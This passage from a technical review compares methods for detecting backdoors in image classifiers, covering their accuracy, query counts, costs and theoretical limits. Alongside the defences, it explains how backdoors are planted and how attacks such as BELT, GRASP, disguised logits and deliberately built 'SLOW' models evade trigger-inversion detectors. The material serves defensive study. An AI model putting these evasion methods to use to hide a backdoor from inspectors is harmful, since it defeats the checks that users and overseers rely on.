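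### Which parts of DeBackdoor matter

Popovic and colleagues' experiments support using a smoother score. When they increased λ well beyond 0.6, which makes cASR more like the ordinary ASR, the AUC fell significantly.

The evidence for annealing is weaker. DeBackdoor cites a plot in which the AUC rises with the number of steps, but the same would probably be true of hill climbing. A direct test would run the same search at a temperature of zero, so that it accepts only improvements, and DeBackdoor reports no such test.

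A batch of 32 images was enough for good accuracy, and larger batches mainly slowed the search. This is surprising for CIFAR-100, where 32 images cover less than a third of the classes. Such a small batch probably works because a strong trigger overrides almost any picture, so the defender doesn't need an example of each class. For patch and blended triggers, 10,000 steps were enough, while WaNet and LIRA needed only 1,000.

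### Rare-event simulation with small numbers

Le Roux and colleagues start from a different idea. Almost no random pattern makes a model give one class an extremely high score, but a trigger does. They therefore treat a working trigger as a rare event, whose probability is

ρ = P( f(X)_c > τ )

Here X is a random input, f(X)_c is the model's score for class c, and τ is a high threshold. Engineers have long used methods for rare events like this, for example to estimate how often a structure will fail.

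Suppose one random pattern in a million gives class c a probability above 0.9. A defender who draws patterns at random would need about a million to find one. Splitting methods break the problem into easier stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) describes how they express a tiny probability as a product of much larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level from the previous one.

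Take the levels 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and suppose that a tenth of the patterns that pass one level also pass the next. The defender draws 1,000 random patterns, and about 100 pass the first level. They copy these 100 until they have 1,000 again, then change each copy slightly at random, undoing any change that takes it back below 0.01. About 100 of the new patterns should pass 0.05, and the defender repeats the process from there. After six rounds, about 100 patterns exceed 0.9, and the estimated probability is

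0.1⁶ = 0.000001

The defender has used 6,000 patterns instead of a million. Each copy needs multiple random changes before it differs much from the original, so the number of queries is several times higher than 6,000, but it is still far below a million.

REStore uses a version called Last Particle, which Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, sets out step by step. It replaces only the worst of N patterns at a time. The lowest score becomes the new threshold, and the program replaces that pattern with a fresh one that scores higher. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N, so after m replacements the estimate is

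ρ ≈ (1 − 1/N)^m

With N = 100, Last Particle takes about 1,375 replacements to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. For an event a thousand times rarer, it needs 50% more replacements, while drawing patterns directly takes a thousand times as many draws.

The rising threshold plays much the same role as the falling temperature in annealing. A pattern's score can drop somewhat as long as it stays above the threshold, which gives the search some freedom to leave a local optimum. Having many patterns also helps, because some may start closer to a working trigger.

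### What REStore recovers from scores and from labels

The search gives the defender a set of high-scoring patterns for each class. The defender can estimate the trigger from the features these patterns share. Patterns for the backdoored class should also reach high scores more often than patterns for the other classes.

Le Roux and colleagues tested three kinds of access: logits, probabilities and labels. A single label doesn't indicate how close a pattern is to working. A defender can get a graded score by applying the same pattern to many images and counting how many the model assigns to class c. This score is coarse, but a search that tries many patterns can keep the few that change a label by luck, even when most have no effect.

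The table gives the ASR of the recovered triggers, from the results that Furon reproduces. Each figure is for the better of the paper's two main search setups. The SIG attack adds faint stripes to the whole picture, and CASIA is a face-recognition dataset.

| Model and attack | Logits | Probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, BadNets | 100% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, SIG | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
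| LeNet-5 on MNIST, WaNet | 30.9% | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-18 on MNIST, BadNets | 100% | 100% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 on MNIST, SIG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 on MNIST, WaNet | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, BadNets | 72.8% | 65.7% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SIG | 55.7% | 51.5% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, WaNet | 21.4% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 on CASIA, BadNets | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
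| ResNet-50 on CASIA, SIG | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 on CASIA, WaNet | 38.8% | 50.3% | 41.5% |

Access to labels alone works almost as well as access to probabilities, with an average ASR of 59% versus 63% across the 12 models. The dataset and the attack matter far more than the type of access. REStore reconstructs triggers almost perfectly on MNIST, except for warping, but only partially on CIFAR-10 and faces.

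A partial trigger can still reveal the target class. On CIFAR-10, the patterns for the backdoored class had two to three times the attack success rate (ASR) of those for other classes. But DeBackdoor's 95% cutoff would reject every trigger that REStore recovered on CIFAR-10 and CASIA, so a defender would have to compare ASRs across classes instead.

REStore is mainly meant to remove triggers from incoming images. This worked well on MNIST with all three kinds of access. On CIFAR-10, it neutralized the BadNets trigger with logits or probabilities but did poorly with labels alone, even though the recovered trigger had nearly the same ASR. Apparently, a recovered trigger can cause misclassification without being accurate enough to guide the removal of the real one.

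In the keynote *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) reports that REStore has a true positive rate above 95% and a false positive rate below 3%, and takes about 50 seconds per model. These rates appear beside examples of cleaned pictures, and the number of models isn't given, so they may be rates for pictures rather than models. They therefore don't establish how often REStore would falsely flag a clean model.

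Le Roux and colleagues also tested two attackers who tried to defeat the logit-based search. One planted a backdoor in every class of a CIFAR-10 model. The recovered triggers still had an average ASR of 94%, although comparing classes wouldn't work against such a model. The other attacker disguised the model's logits. The recovered trigger had an ASR of 83%, while the ASR of the attacker's own trigger fell to 91%.

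### Triggers outside the templates

The obvious objection to DeBackdoor is that it finds only the kinds of trigger covered by its list of templates. Popovic and colleagues largely accept this and compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new attack until someone adds a description of it. But they argue that the templates are broad, that adding one is easy, and that a new attack often resembles an old one closely enough for an existing template to catch it.

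Some of DeBackdoor's evidence that it can detect triggers outside its template is weaker than it looks. The paper cites two attacks that the method detected with the generic patch template. One places patches in different positions for different models, and the other uses a network to generate many different patches. Both attacks still use small patches, so the template largely covers them.

LIRA is a better example, because the noise template only approximates it. DeBackdoor detected it because training a model to respond to one kind of trigger often makes it respond to others. Popovic and colleagues found such unintended triggers even in ordinary patch attacks. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patches barely resembled the real ones (a texture similarity of 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match), yet they usually had a higher ASR. A template therefore doesn't have to contain the attacker's trigger,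 as long as it contains some pattern that works.

The best evidence comes from a natural trigger. The attacker trained ResNet-50 models to misclassify pictures of rams only when the ram stood in a green meadow. None of the templates describes a meadow, but DeBackdoor detected all of these backdoors without a false alarm. FreeEagle detected 62%, and Neural Cleanse detected none. Perhaps a green blend or filter was close enough to a meadow, but the paper doesn't report which template worked. This test also covered only one trigger on one dataset.

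The WaNet results are weak evidence of how DeBackdoor would handle unfamiliar attacks, because its warp template used the attack's own formula and the same range of grid sizes. It would be more informative to remove that template and test whether the other four could still detect WaNet, but Popovic and colleagues don't report such a test. REStore can't warp images, so its results hint at what would happen. The triggers it recovered for WaNet had ASRs between 15% and 66%, so some by-product triggers exist, but none would pass DeBackdoor's usual cutoff.

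Each added template also lengthens the search and creates another chance of flagging a clean model by mistake. Defenders can only write templates for attacks they already know about, and an attacker who reads the list can choose a trigger it doesn't cover. Kallas warns that defenses built for one family of triggers "crumble against new ones". Furon considers fixed triggers in a fixed place a solved problem and expects the next generation to adapt to each image.

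An attacker could also remove some of the alternative triggers that DeBackdoor relies on. BELT, an attack that Hwang and Seok describe, would do this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. It could make the search harder even with the right template, because a nearly correct trigger would no longer raise the cASR. REStore has the same vulnerability, since its population can only improve if partly correct patterns score higher than random ones. The eight attacks in DeBackdoor's tests don't include BELT.

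## How many queries it takes to recover a working trigger

DeBackdoor often finds triggers that look nothing like the attacker's but work at least as well. Hwang and Seok count any such trigger as a success. They look for the smallest number of queries any method would need to find one with label-only access, even with unlimited computing time between queries, and don't propose a detector.

### Any trigger that works will do

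The defender has a list of candidate triggers and knows the target class t. The success rate of a candidate z is

g(z) = P( f(T_z(X)) = t )

where X is a random image from any class except t, and T_z(X) is that image with the trigger applied. Functional recovery means naming any candidate whose success rate is at least a threshold τ, such as 90%. It doesn't have to be the planted trigger. The defender doesn't even have to have tried it, since they may find it by elimination.

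A defender needs only a working trigger to detect a backdoor. If a small stamp sends nearly every image to one class, the defender has reason to reject the model, even if the attacker used a different stamp. A working trigger should also be easier to find than the planted one, because a backdoored model usually responds to many triggers.

B3D, which searches with class probabilities, often recovered triggers in the wrong place. To find out why, Dong and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers and moved each trigger to every position in the image. Many positions besides the original gave a high attack success rate. On ImageNet, the recovered triggers didn't resemble the planted ones.

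*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) ran 50 searches from different random starts on each of ten traffic-sign models backdoored with 2×2 patches. The searches found different patches, all highly effective, that usually fell into four to six clusters per model. The patch closest to the planted one had an average color error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, the closest of 50 randomly colored patches would be off by about 0.25, so even the best match was only moderately close.

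*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) calls the full set of working triggers the "valid trigger distribution" and tries to model all of it. Its aim is to repair the classifier, and retraining on a single recovered trigger works only if that trigger resembles the attacker's.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that detection is easier than people had assumed, because finding any change that activates the backdoor is enough. They measured how the planted trigger shifts a model's internal activations on average, then searched for changes to each image that cause a similar shift and make the target class more likely. These changes succeeded on 63% to 100% of images, depending on the model and the attack.

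This is weaker support than it seems because Abad and colleagues made a separate change for each image, whereas functional recovery requires one trigger that works on most images. They leave such universal triggers to future work. They also allowed each color value to change by up to 32 out of 255, which is often enough to fool a clean model too. They don't report running the search on clean models.

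A working trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if it is small. Large stamps can work on clean models too, so the list of candidates has to leave them out.

### Trying candidates at random

The simplest method is to draw L candidates at random, test each on r images, and return one whose measured success rate reaches τ. This can fail because none of the candidates works or because the r images give a misleading measurement. Hwang and Seok bound the chance of failure by

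(1 − ρ)^L + 2L · e^(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work. The margin η is the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, every candidate succeeds on either at most 70% or at least 90% of images.

The first term is the chance that all L draws miss. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of r yes-or-no results is likely to be from the true rate. The factor L is there because any of the L measurements could be inaccurate.

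To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the defender can allow δ/2 for each term. Solving for L and r and rounding up gives

L = ln(2/δ) / ρ

r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the margin is 0.1 and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then L = ln(40) / 0.001, or 3,689 candidates, and r = ln(295,120) / 0.02, or 630 images. The total is 3,689 × 630, or about 2.3 million queries. The proof still holds if the defender uses the same 630 images for every candidate, so finding enough images is much less of a problem than making enough queries.

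The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Share of candidates that work | Margin | Candidates | Images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 3,689 | 40 | 148,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 3,689 | 630 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,689 | 2,520 | 9.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 3,688,880 | 976 | 3.6 billion |

A margin of 0.4 is realistic if each candidate works on either at least 90% of images or at most 10%, because the defender can then set the threshold at 50%. The share of candidates that work affects the number of queries more, and the defender doesn't know it in advance. If only one candidate in a million works, random sampling is impractical, and the defender needs a search that uses the results of earlier queries.

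These figures are enough for random sampling to succeed, but they aren't a minimum. A defender could save many queries by dropping a candidate after a few clear failures.

### Two families that look equally hard

The success rates of the triggers alone do not determine how much information a search can gain from earlier answers. Hwang and Seok prove this with two artificial families of models, which they call FAST and SLOW.

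In the version with 24 models, the defender knows all 24 but not which one they are inspecting. There are 24 triggers, and each works on exactly one model. A query applies one trigger to a fixed image and returns a label. Label 0 is the target class, and labels 1 to 4 are other classes.

In both families, every trigger has a success rate of 100% on its own model and 0% on the rest. For every query, the number of models that return each label is also the same in both families. By these measures, the two families should be equally hard.

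The difference is which models return each label. The table shows the labels that 16 of the models return for four triggers, A to D, none of which works on any of the 16. Each string lists the labels in model order, starting with model 1 or model 9.

| Family and trigger | Models 1–8 | Models 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| FAST, A | 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 | 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 |
| FAST, B | 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 | 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 |
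| FAST, C | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 |
| FAST, D | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 |
| SLOW, A | 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 2 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| SLOW, B | 2 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| SLOW, C | 2 2 1 2 2 2 2 2 | 1 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 |
| SLOW, D | 2 2 2 1 2 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 1 |

Every row contains eight 1s and eight 2s. Suppose the defender has model 8. In FAST, triggers A to D return 2, 2, 2 and 1, and no other model gives that combination. These four queries identify the model, and therefore its trigger, without the defender having to try it.

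In SLOW, trigger A returns 2, which leaves models 2 to 9. Trigger B also returns 2, which rules out models 2 and 9 and leaves six. Each later query rules out only one model, so the defender needs seven queries in total.

Asking the queries in a cleverer order wouldn't reduce the number needed in the worst case. In SLOW, all of models 1 to 8 except at most one give the same answer to any query, so in the worst case each query rules out at most one of these eight. In FAST, four queries is also the minimum, because each query has only two possible answers on the 16 models, so three queries can tell apart at most eight.

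A and the similar triggers work only on the remaining eight models. These models return label 0, 3 or 4 for those triggers, and the answers are the same in both families, so the first answer shows which group the model belongs to.

Suppose each query reveals only whether the target class appeared. Every entry in the table becomes "no", so the two families look identical and the defender has to try the triggers one by one, which takes up to 23 queries. FAST needs fewer queries only because it can use labels 1 and 2 to tell the families apart, even though neither label indicates that a trigger works.

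For H possible models, the smallest numbers of queries that guarantee success are:

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, target class yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| H | log₂(2H/3) | H/3 − 1 | H − 1 |

The formulas apply to H = 12, 24, 48 and further doublings. Doubling the number of models adds one query in FAST but roughly doubles the number of queries in SLOW. With about 1.6 million models, FAST would take 20 queries and SLOW 524,287.

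SLOW still takes more queries than FAST when some failures are acceptable. With 48 models and a 50% chance of failure, SLOW takes at least seven queries. The difference also remains when each trigger works on two models, so that the defender can find a working trigger without identifying the model. With 48 models, that variant takes four queries in FAST and eight in SLOW.

### Reproducing the tables in trained networks

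Hwang and Seok then trained real classifiers to behave like the models in the tables. They used ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and 4×4 triggers of eight white and eight black pixels in the bottom right corner. For each possible model in the three sizes, they trained one FAST and one SLOW network to return the prescribed label for every trigger, for a total of 168 networks.

The networks matched the tables in all 6,048 answers on the fixed image. In each network, only the intended trigger passed a 90% threshold on 9,000 test images, and its success rate was at least 99.97%. Each network classified at least 94.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the clean network they all started from.

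This experiment shows that an ordinary network can follow such a table and still classify well, so an attacker could build SLOW models on purpose. In an ordinary attack, though, nobody trains the model to give a particular wrong label for each failed trigger. The model will probably return the picture's true class in most cases, and the defender will learn little from that. The experiment doesn't test the theory, because the query counts follow logically once the answers match.

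### What applies to a real inspection

A real defender has no list of possible models or short list of triggers, and usually doesn't know the target class. Even for the kind of trigger used in the experiment, there are 12,870 ways to arrange eight white and eight black pixels in a 4×4 square, and the largest test used 48 of them. The defender also has to test each candidate on several images, because a candidate may fool the classifier on one image and fail on most others.

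Every model in both families also has a backdoor. The query counts are for finding a trigger in a model known to have one, while an inspector usually has to determine first whether a model has a backdoor. The specific numbers therefore don't apply to real inspections.

The lower limit for SLOW also applies to a defender who lacks the list of models, since that defender can't do better than one who has it. So no method that uses only the labels returned for one fixed image can guarantee finding the trigger of a SLOW model in fewer queries. The families also rule out any general formula that predicts the number of queries from success rates and label frequencies alone.

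Here too, the best method with full labels never needs more queries than the best one with yes-or-no answers, since the defender can ignore the extra information. Current label-only methods ignore it. The AEVA detector of Guo and colleagues records only whether the model returned the candidate class, and REStore counts how many images the model assigns to that class. Both might save queries by using the other labels.

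An experiment by Hwang and Seok suggests this is difficult in practice. They ran a search five times on each of 24 CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary BadNets backdoors. Each candidate trigger was a set of white pixels within an 8×8 area, and the search used earlier results to choose which pixel to add or remove next. Testing one candidate took 96 queries. The table shows how often the search returned a trigger with an ASR of at least 90% on other images.

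| Queries | Target class yes or no | Full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 8,192 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 32,768 | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The difference in the last row is three trials out of 120, so the labels barely helped this search, though a better search might gain more from them.

The search may not have gained much from learning, either. After 1,536 queries, it had tried only its 16 random starting candidates, but it had already found a working trigger in 10.8% of trials. If every network had the same share of working candidates, that share would be about one in 140. Drawing more candidates at random would then succeed in about 46% of trials after 8,192 queries and 91% after 32,768, which is no worse than the search did. The share probably varies between networks, which would make random drawing less successful. The paper doesn't include a purely random search for comparison.

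Even with 32,768 queries, the same search succeeded in at most 8% of trials on two kinds of backdoor built to resist trigger inversion.

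## Accuracy and cost compared across the methods

Hwang and Seok's search took tens of thousands of queries to find a trigger in most trials, even with the target class given in advance. A detector that has to check every class usually needs millions of queries.

### The published results side by side

The table gives the main test of each method from the paper that introduced it. The last column gives the difference from Neural Cleanse in the same paper, unless otherwise noted. FRED is missing because it removes backdoors rather than detecting them. The percentages for DL-TND, B3D, B3D-SS, AEVA and DeBackdoor combine the published results of several tests.

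| Method | Access and data | What it recovers | Test statistic | Models tested | Score | Against the white-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | White-box, thousands of images | Mask and pattern per class | Unusually small mask | 6 backdoored, plus clean ones | All correct | – |
| DeepInspect | White-box, no images | Trigger per class | Unusually small trigger | 5 backdoored, plus clean ones | All correct | Caught three trigger sizes that the baseline missed |
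| DL-TND | White-box, 2 to 5 images per class | Shared and individual stamps | Similarity of activations | 170 | 97.6% | +37.6 points |
| DF-TND | White-box, no images | Stamp per seed image | Rise in a class's logit | 20 | AUC 0.99 | 0 to 0.01 below its own result with photographs |
| SmoothInv | White-box, one image | Perturbation per class | ASR on other images | 4 backdoored | Trigger ASR of 72% to 99.5% | Baseline's triggers: 0% to 16% |
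| CLIP-Inspector | White-box, 1,000 unrelated images | Perturbation per class | High ASR and low loss | 50 | AUC 0.973 | +0.478 |
| B3D | Scores, 500 to 12,630 images | Mask and pattern per class | Unusually small mask | 572 | 97.7% | +0.9 points |
| B3D-SS | Scores, synthetic images | Mask and pattern per class | Unusually small mask | 572 | 97.6% | +0.7 points |
| AEVA | Labels, 40 images per class | Perturbation per image | Unusually high peak | 1,440 | 96.2% | +1.1 points (3.1 below DL-TND) |
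| DeBackdoor | Scores, 32 images | Trigger from a template | cASR above 95% | About 5,400 | 96.4% of backdoors in 24 tests | +57.7 points |
| REStore | Scores or labels, many images | Set of patterns per class | ASR compared across classes | 12 backdoored | Trigger ASR of 63% (scores) or 59% (labels) | – |

The large leads in the last column come from tests in which Neural Cleanse performed poorly. It classified about 97% of the models correctly in the B3D paper and 95% in the AEVA paper, but only 60% in the DL-TND paper. In the DeBackdoor comparison, it detected 39% of the backdoors.

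### Why the scores can't be ranked

*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defenses, found that the way researchers test them makes fair comparison nearly impossible. Popovic and colleagues make the same criticism. Each paper uses its own attacks, baselines and data, and many researchers don't publish or maintain their code.

The gap between B3D and AEVA on backdoored models depends on what counts as a correct detection. On CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors, both score 86.7% if the detector must name the target class and no other, which is the rule Guo and colleagues use for AEVA. B3D gets 130 of its 150 backdoored models right by this rule, although it flagged 98% of them as backdoored. Accuracy on clean models was also similar, at 96.0% for B3D and 95.4% for AEVA.

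Even this tie doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because they were tested on different models. Dong and colleagues used triggers of one to nine pixels and trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Guo and colleagues used 4×4 squares and did augment their data. Augmentation also moves the trigger, and when Dong and colleagues tried it on a model with a one-pixel trigger, the trigger worked in many positions, which could make a backdoor easier to find.

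Some test models are deliberately made hard to detect. For the Trojan Detection Challenge models that Popovic and colleagues used, the attacker fine-tuned clean models to add the backdoor, with extra losses that kept them statistically similar to clean ones. Popovic and colleagues report that the target class in these models often lacks the unusually small trigger that Neural Cleanse looks for.

Guo and colleagues chose AEVA's cutoff on a separate set of models, whereas DeBackdoor normally uses a fixed attack success rate (ASR) of 95%. Definitions of ASR also vary. For DeBackdoor, Popovic and colleagues include images that already belong to the target class, so in a balanced ten-class dataset a trigger with no effect has an ASR of about 10%, and one that works on about 94.4% of the other images reaches the cutoff.

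In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu and colleagues retuned the thresholds of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD for every combination of architecture and dataset because the original values no longer worked best. Retuning helps these older detectors, but it requires reference models that most defenders don't have.

Neural Cleanse isn't a stable yardstick either. These are some of its published results on CIFAR-10:

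| Source | Backdoors | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Patches of 1 to 9 pixels, ResNet-18 | 98.7% | 16.0% |
| Popovic and colleagues | Patch, VGG-16 | 90% | 0% |
| Popovic and colleagues | Photo filter, VGG-16 | 13% | 5% |
| Popovic and colleagues | Patch that affects one source class, VGG-16 | 7% | 5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten attacks, six architectures | 52.8% | 18.2% |

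"Better than Neural Cleanse" can therefore mean better than a detector that catches nearly everything or better than one that catches almost nothing.

### Re-tests of B3D and AEVA

Popovic and colleagues ran both detectors on the Trojan Detection Challenge models and on models backdoored with four newer attacks. They have a stake in the results because their own method, DeBackdoor, competes with both detectors.

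On the Challenge models, B3D and AEVA did worse than DeBackdoor at detecting the backdoor, identifying the target class and reconstructing the trigger. This is the more damaging result because both methods are designed to detect patch triggers.

AEVA was close to random guessing on the warping attack WaNet, and B3D beat chance only on MNIST. Both did better on LIRA. In AEVA's own paper, its AUC was never below 0.93. But neither paper claimed to detect warping, so the WaNet results show the limits of the two methods without contradicting the original figures.

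B3D and AEVA remained effective against the other two attacks, which use small patches. They detected the attack that varies the patch's position from model to model about as reliably as DeBackdoor did. The other attack, c-BaN, plants two to ten triggers in one model. B3D and AEVA tended to detect it better as the number of triggers rose, because a detector only has to find one of them.

Guo and colleagues had found the opposite for AEVA when one class had several triggers. The results may differ because c-BaN's triggers target different classes. The main text of the DeBackdoor paper says they do, but its appendix says they all target the same class.

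The re-tests may also not have treated B3D and AEVA quite as published. Popovic and colleagues describe both as hill climbing, but both follow estimated gradients. They also write that both look for a class with an unusually small trigger, but AEVA looks for an unusually high peak. These may just be loose descriptions, but a re-test by someone without a competing detector would be stronger evidence.

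### A 2026 re-test of the data-free detectors

Yu and colleagues tested several white-box detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, with up to ten attacks per dataset. FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE, like DF-TND, need no images from the model's task.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time for a 200-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 14% | Over 24 hours |
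| DF-TND | 22% | 10% | 11.3 hours |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% | 30 minutes |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% | 30 minutes |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 5.3 hours |

(The paper prints a total of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but that is lower than its rate on any of the four datasets. The 58% here comes from adding up the datasets.)

FreeEagle's performance dropped the most. In the results that Popovic and colleagues reproduce, it detected 71% to 98% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, depending on the trigger, and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. In the new test, it detected 27% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones. Six of the ten attacks in the new test use less visible changes, such as warping, which probably explains part of the drop.

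BARBIE, by contrast, flags so many clean models that a positive result is weak evidence of a backdoor. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is the variety among their clean models, which they trained from scratch with different random seeds. If so, tests on a handful of similar clean models probably underestimate other detectors' false-alarm rates too.

### Counting the queries

A B3D step tries 100 stamps on every image in a batch. Neural Cleanse needs only one forward and one backward pass per image, so a B3D step takes dozens of times as much computation. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and don't give a number of steps or a batch size. With batches of 32 images, 1,000 steps and ten classes, the total is

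100 × 32 × 1,000 × 10 = 32 million queries

B3D-SS also has to generate its 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Each update takes 50 queries per image, or 50,000 for the full set, so 100 updates would add 5 million queries before the trigger search begins.

With AEVA's 40 images per class and 200 queries per gradient estimate, one estimate for every image and candidate class costs

200 × 40 × 9 × 10 = 720,000 queries for CIFAR-10

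200 × 40 × 199 × 200 = 318.4 million queries for TinyImageNet

This covers only one of the many rounds the search needs. On CIFAR-10, the binary searches add comparatively few queries, about 18 per image in each round.

The number of queries AEVA needs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, because it tests each class as a possible backdoor target using images from the others. A defender can make far fewer queries by using fewer source classes. With images from only eight classes, a round on TinyImageNet takes about 12.8 million queries, and AEVA still detected most of the backdoors.

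DeBackdoor uses 32 images and 10,000 steps per class for its patch template, so ten classes take 3.2 million queries. The blend template takes another 3.2 million. The published pseudocode rescores the current trigger at every step, which would double these figures, but storing the score avoids this.

To turn queries into money, assume a price of $1 per 1,000 images:

| Search | Queries | Cost at the assumed price |
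|---|---|---|
| AEVA, CIFAR-10, one round | 720,000 | $720 |
| DeBackdoor, ten classes, patch template | 3.2 million | $3,200 |
| B3D, ten classes, 1,000 steps | 32 million | $32,000 |
| AEVA, TinyImageNet, one round | 318.4 million | $318,400 |

This order could easily change. B3D would need as many queries as DeBackdoor if 100 steps were enough, and AEVA would exceed DeBackdoor's count in its fifth round. Determining which method needs the fewest queries would require running all three on the same models and recording how many each uses to reach a given accuracy.

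A defender who has the classifier as a sealed program spends computing time instead. DeBackdoor's patch search took 66 seconds per class for CIFAR-10 on one V100 graphics card, or about 11 minutes for all ten classes, running about 4,800 queries per second. At that speed, B3D's 32 million queries would take just under two hours.

Over a network, the wait for responses matters more. At the 70 milliseconds per query that Fredrikson and colleagues measured, 3.2 million queries sent one after another take 2.6 days, and 32 million take 26 days. Sending queries in batches would cut this time a lot, if the service allows it.

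### What inversion achieved with full access

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report how trigger inversion performed in the US government's TrojAI program. Competing teams submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on models the teams hadn't seen. The detectors had full access to the weights. These are the AUCs for image classifiers:

| Round | Purdue and UMass | SRI | Indiana |
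|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best TrojAI result is an AUC of 0.93, while several detectors with less access reached 0.97 or more in their own papers. Losing the gradients is unlikely to make detection easier, so TrojAI's hidden models were probably a harder test. Results also varied widely between teams, and in February 2021 two teams with the same access to the same models had AUCs 0.32 apart.

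K-Arm, from the Purdue and UMass team, saves time by switching between classes during the search instead of finishing one before starting the next. It prioritizes classes whose triggers are already small or are shrinking fast, with some randomness to avoid dropping the target class too early. In one model, the target class's trigger was still larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS, an older detector that looks for compromised neurons. The same approach could reduce the number of queries needed for B3D's class-by-class search.

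Even methods with access to the model's weights produced false alarms. A clean model can have a natural trigger, meaning a strong feature of one class that also acts as a trigger when stamped on images of another. Ex-Ray, an add-on from the same team, compares the neurons that a recovered trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. Ex-Ray has to read and replace activations inside the network, so a defender with only API access can't use it.

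Attackers can also interfere with the search for the trigger. GRASP, an attack developed in the program, changes how the model responds around images that contain the trigger, so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger while the backdoor keeps working. GRASP would probably also work against B3D, because B3D follows an estimate of the same gradient.

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, but warn that it takes a lot of computation and careful tuning.

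### A detector that only reads the last layer

Yu and colleagues propose DFBScanner, which needs the weights but no images, and doesn't search for a trigger at all. It examines only the last layer, which computes the logit of class i as

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

where f(x) is the list of activations that the rest of the network produces, w_i holds the weights of class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. When the attacker trains on a stamped picture x̂ labeled as the target class t, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

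(1 − p_t) · f(x̂) to w_t, and of 1 − p_t to b_t

where p_t is the model's current probability for class t. The stamped pictures come from many classes, so they keep pushing the target's weights toward whatever activations the trigger causes, and they keep raising its bias.

The traces differ from model to model. An earlier detector, DQ, looks only for a class with a high average weight, and it detected 64% of the backdoored models in this test with 11% false alarms. In one ResNet-18 model with a blended trigger, the target class had an unremarkable average weight but the highest bias of all.

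DFBScanner starts with 62 indicators, including the average weight, the bias and how closely a class's weights resemble those of other classes. It selects the useful ones, averages them into a score for each class, and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the cosine similarity is too low, it reports a backdoor in the class with the highest score.

In the 1,200-model test, DFBScanner took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. It detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and flagged 2 of the 210 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. This is the rate given in the paper's abstract, but it was 4.2% on a larger set of 382 clean models. The detection rate stayed at 97.2% on 4,320 backdoored models.

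The scan itself takes little compute, but Yu and colleagues first had to train 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and the threshold. A model-sharing platform could train that many models, but someone inspecting a single unusual model probably couldn't. The scan also produces no trigger that the defender could test on real pictures after it flags a model. It did well on a test set that included a vision transformer, but Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in general gets much worse on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.
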